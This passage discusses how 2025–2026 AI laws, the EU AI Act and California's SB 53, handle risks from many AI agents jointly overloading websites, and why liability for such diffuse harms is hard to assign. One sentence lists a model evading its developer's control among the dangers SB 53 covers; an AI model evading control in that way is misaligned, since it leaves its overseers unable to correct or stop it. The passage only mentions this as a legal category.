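The main AI laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with individual models or particular uses. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. The definition includes harm that can spread widely, so it could cover some failures caused by many agents running on the same model. But the definition ties the risk to the model's advanced capabilities, and the Act sets no limit on the total load that ordinary agents place on a website.

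California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and involves a specified danger, such as a model helping with weapons or evading its developer's control. A day-long outage caused by too many harmless requests would not qualify.

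Reid and colleagues leave the legal questions to lawyers and make no policy recommendations, but they point out that some harms have no decisive contributor to sue. Suppose 10,000 operators together cause an outage that costs $1 million. Each operator's share is $100, far less than the cost of a lawsuit, and any of them could truthfully say that the service would have failed even without its agent.

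Making every agent's owner legally responsible would not fully prevent these failures. As *An Economy of AI Agents* explains, few legal systems hold people liable for events they could not foresee or control, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee little of what it does. A service can avoid some of these difficulties by charging for requests through its terms of use, because it then doesn't have to prove who caused an outage, but it does have to know whom to bill.
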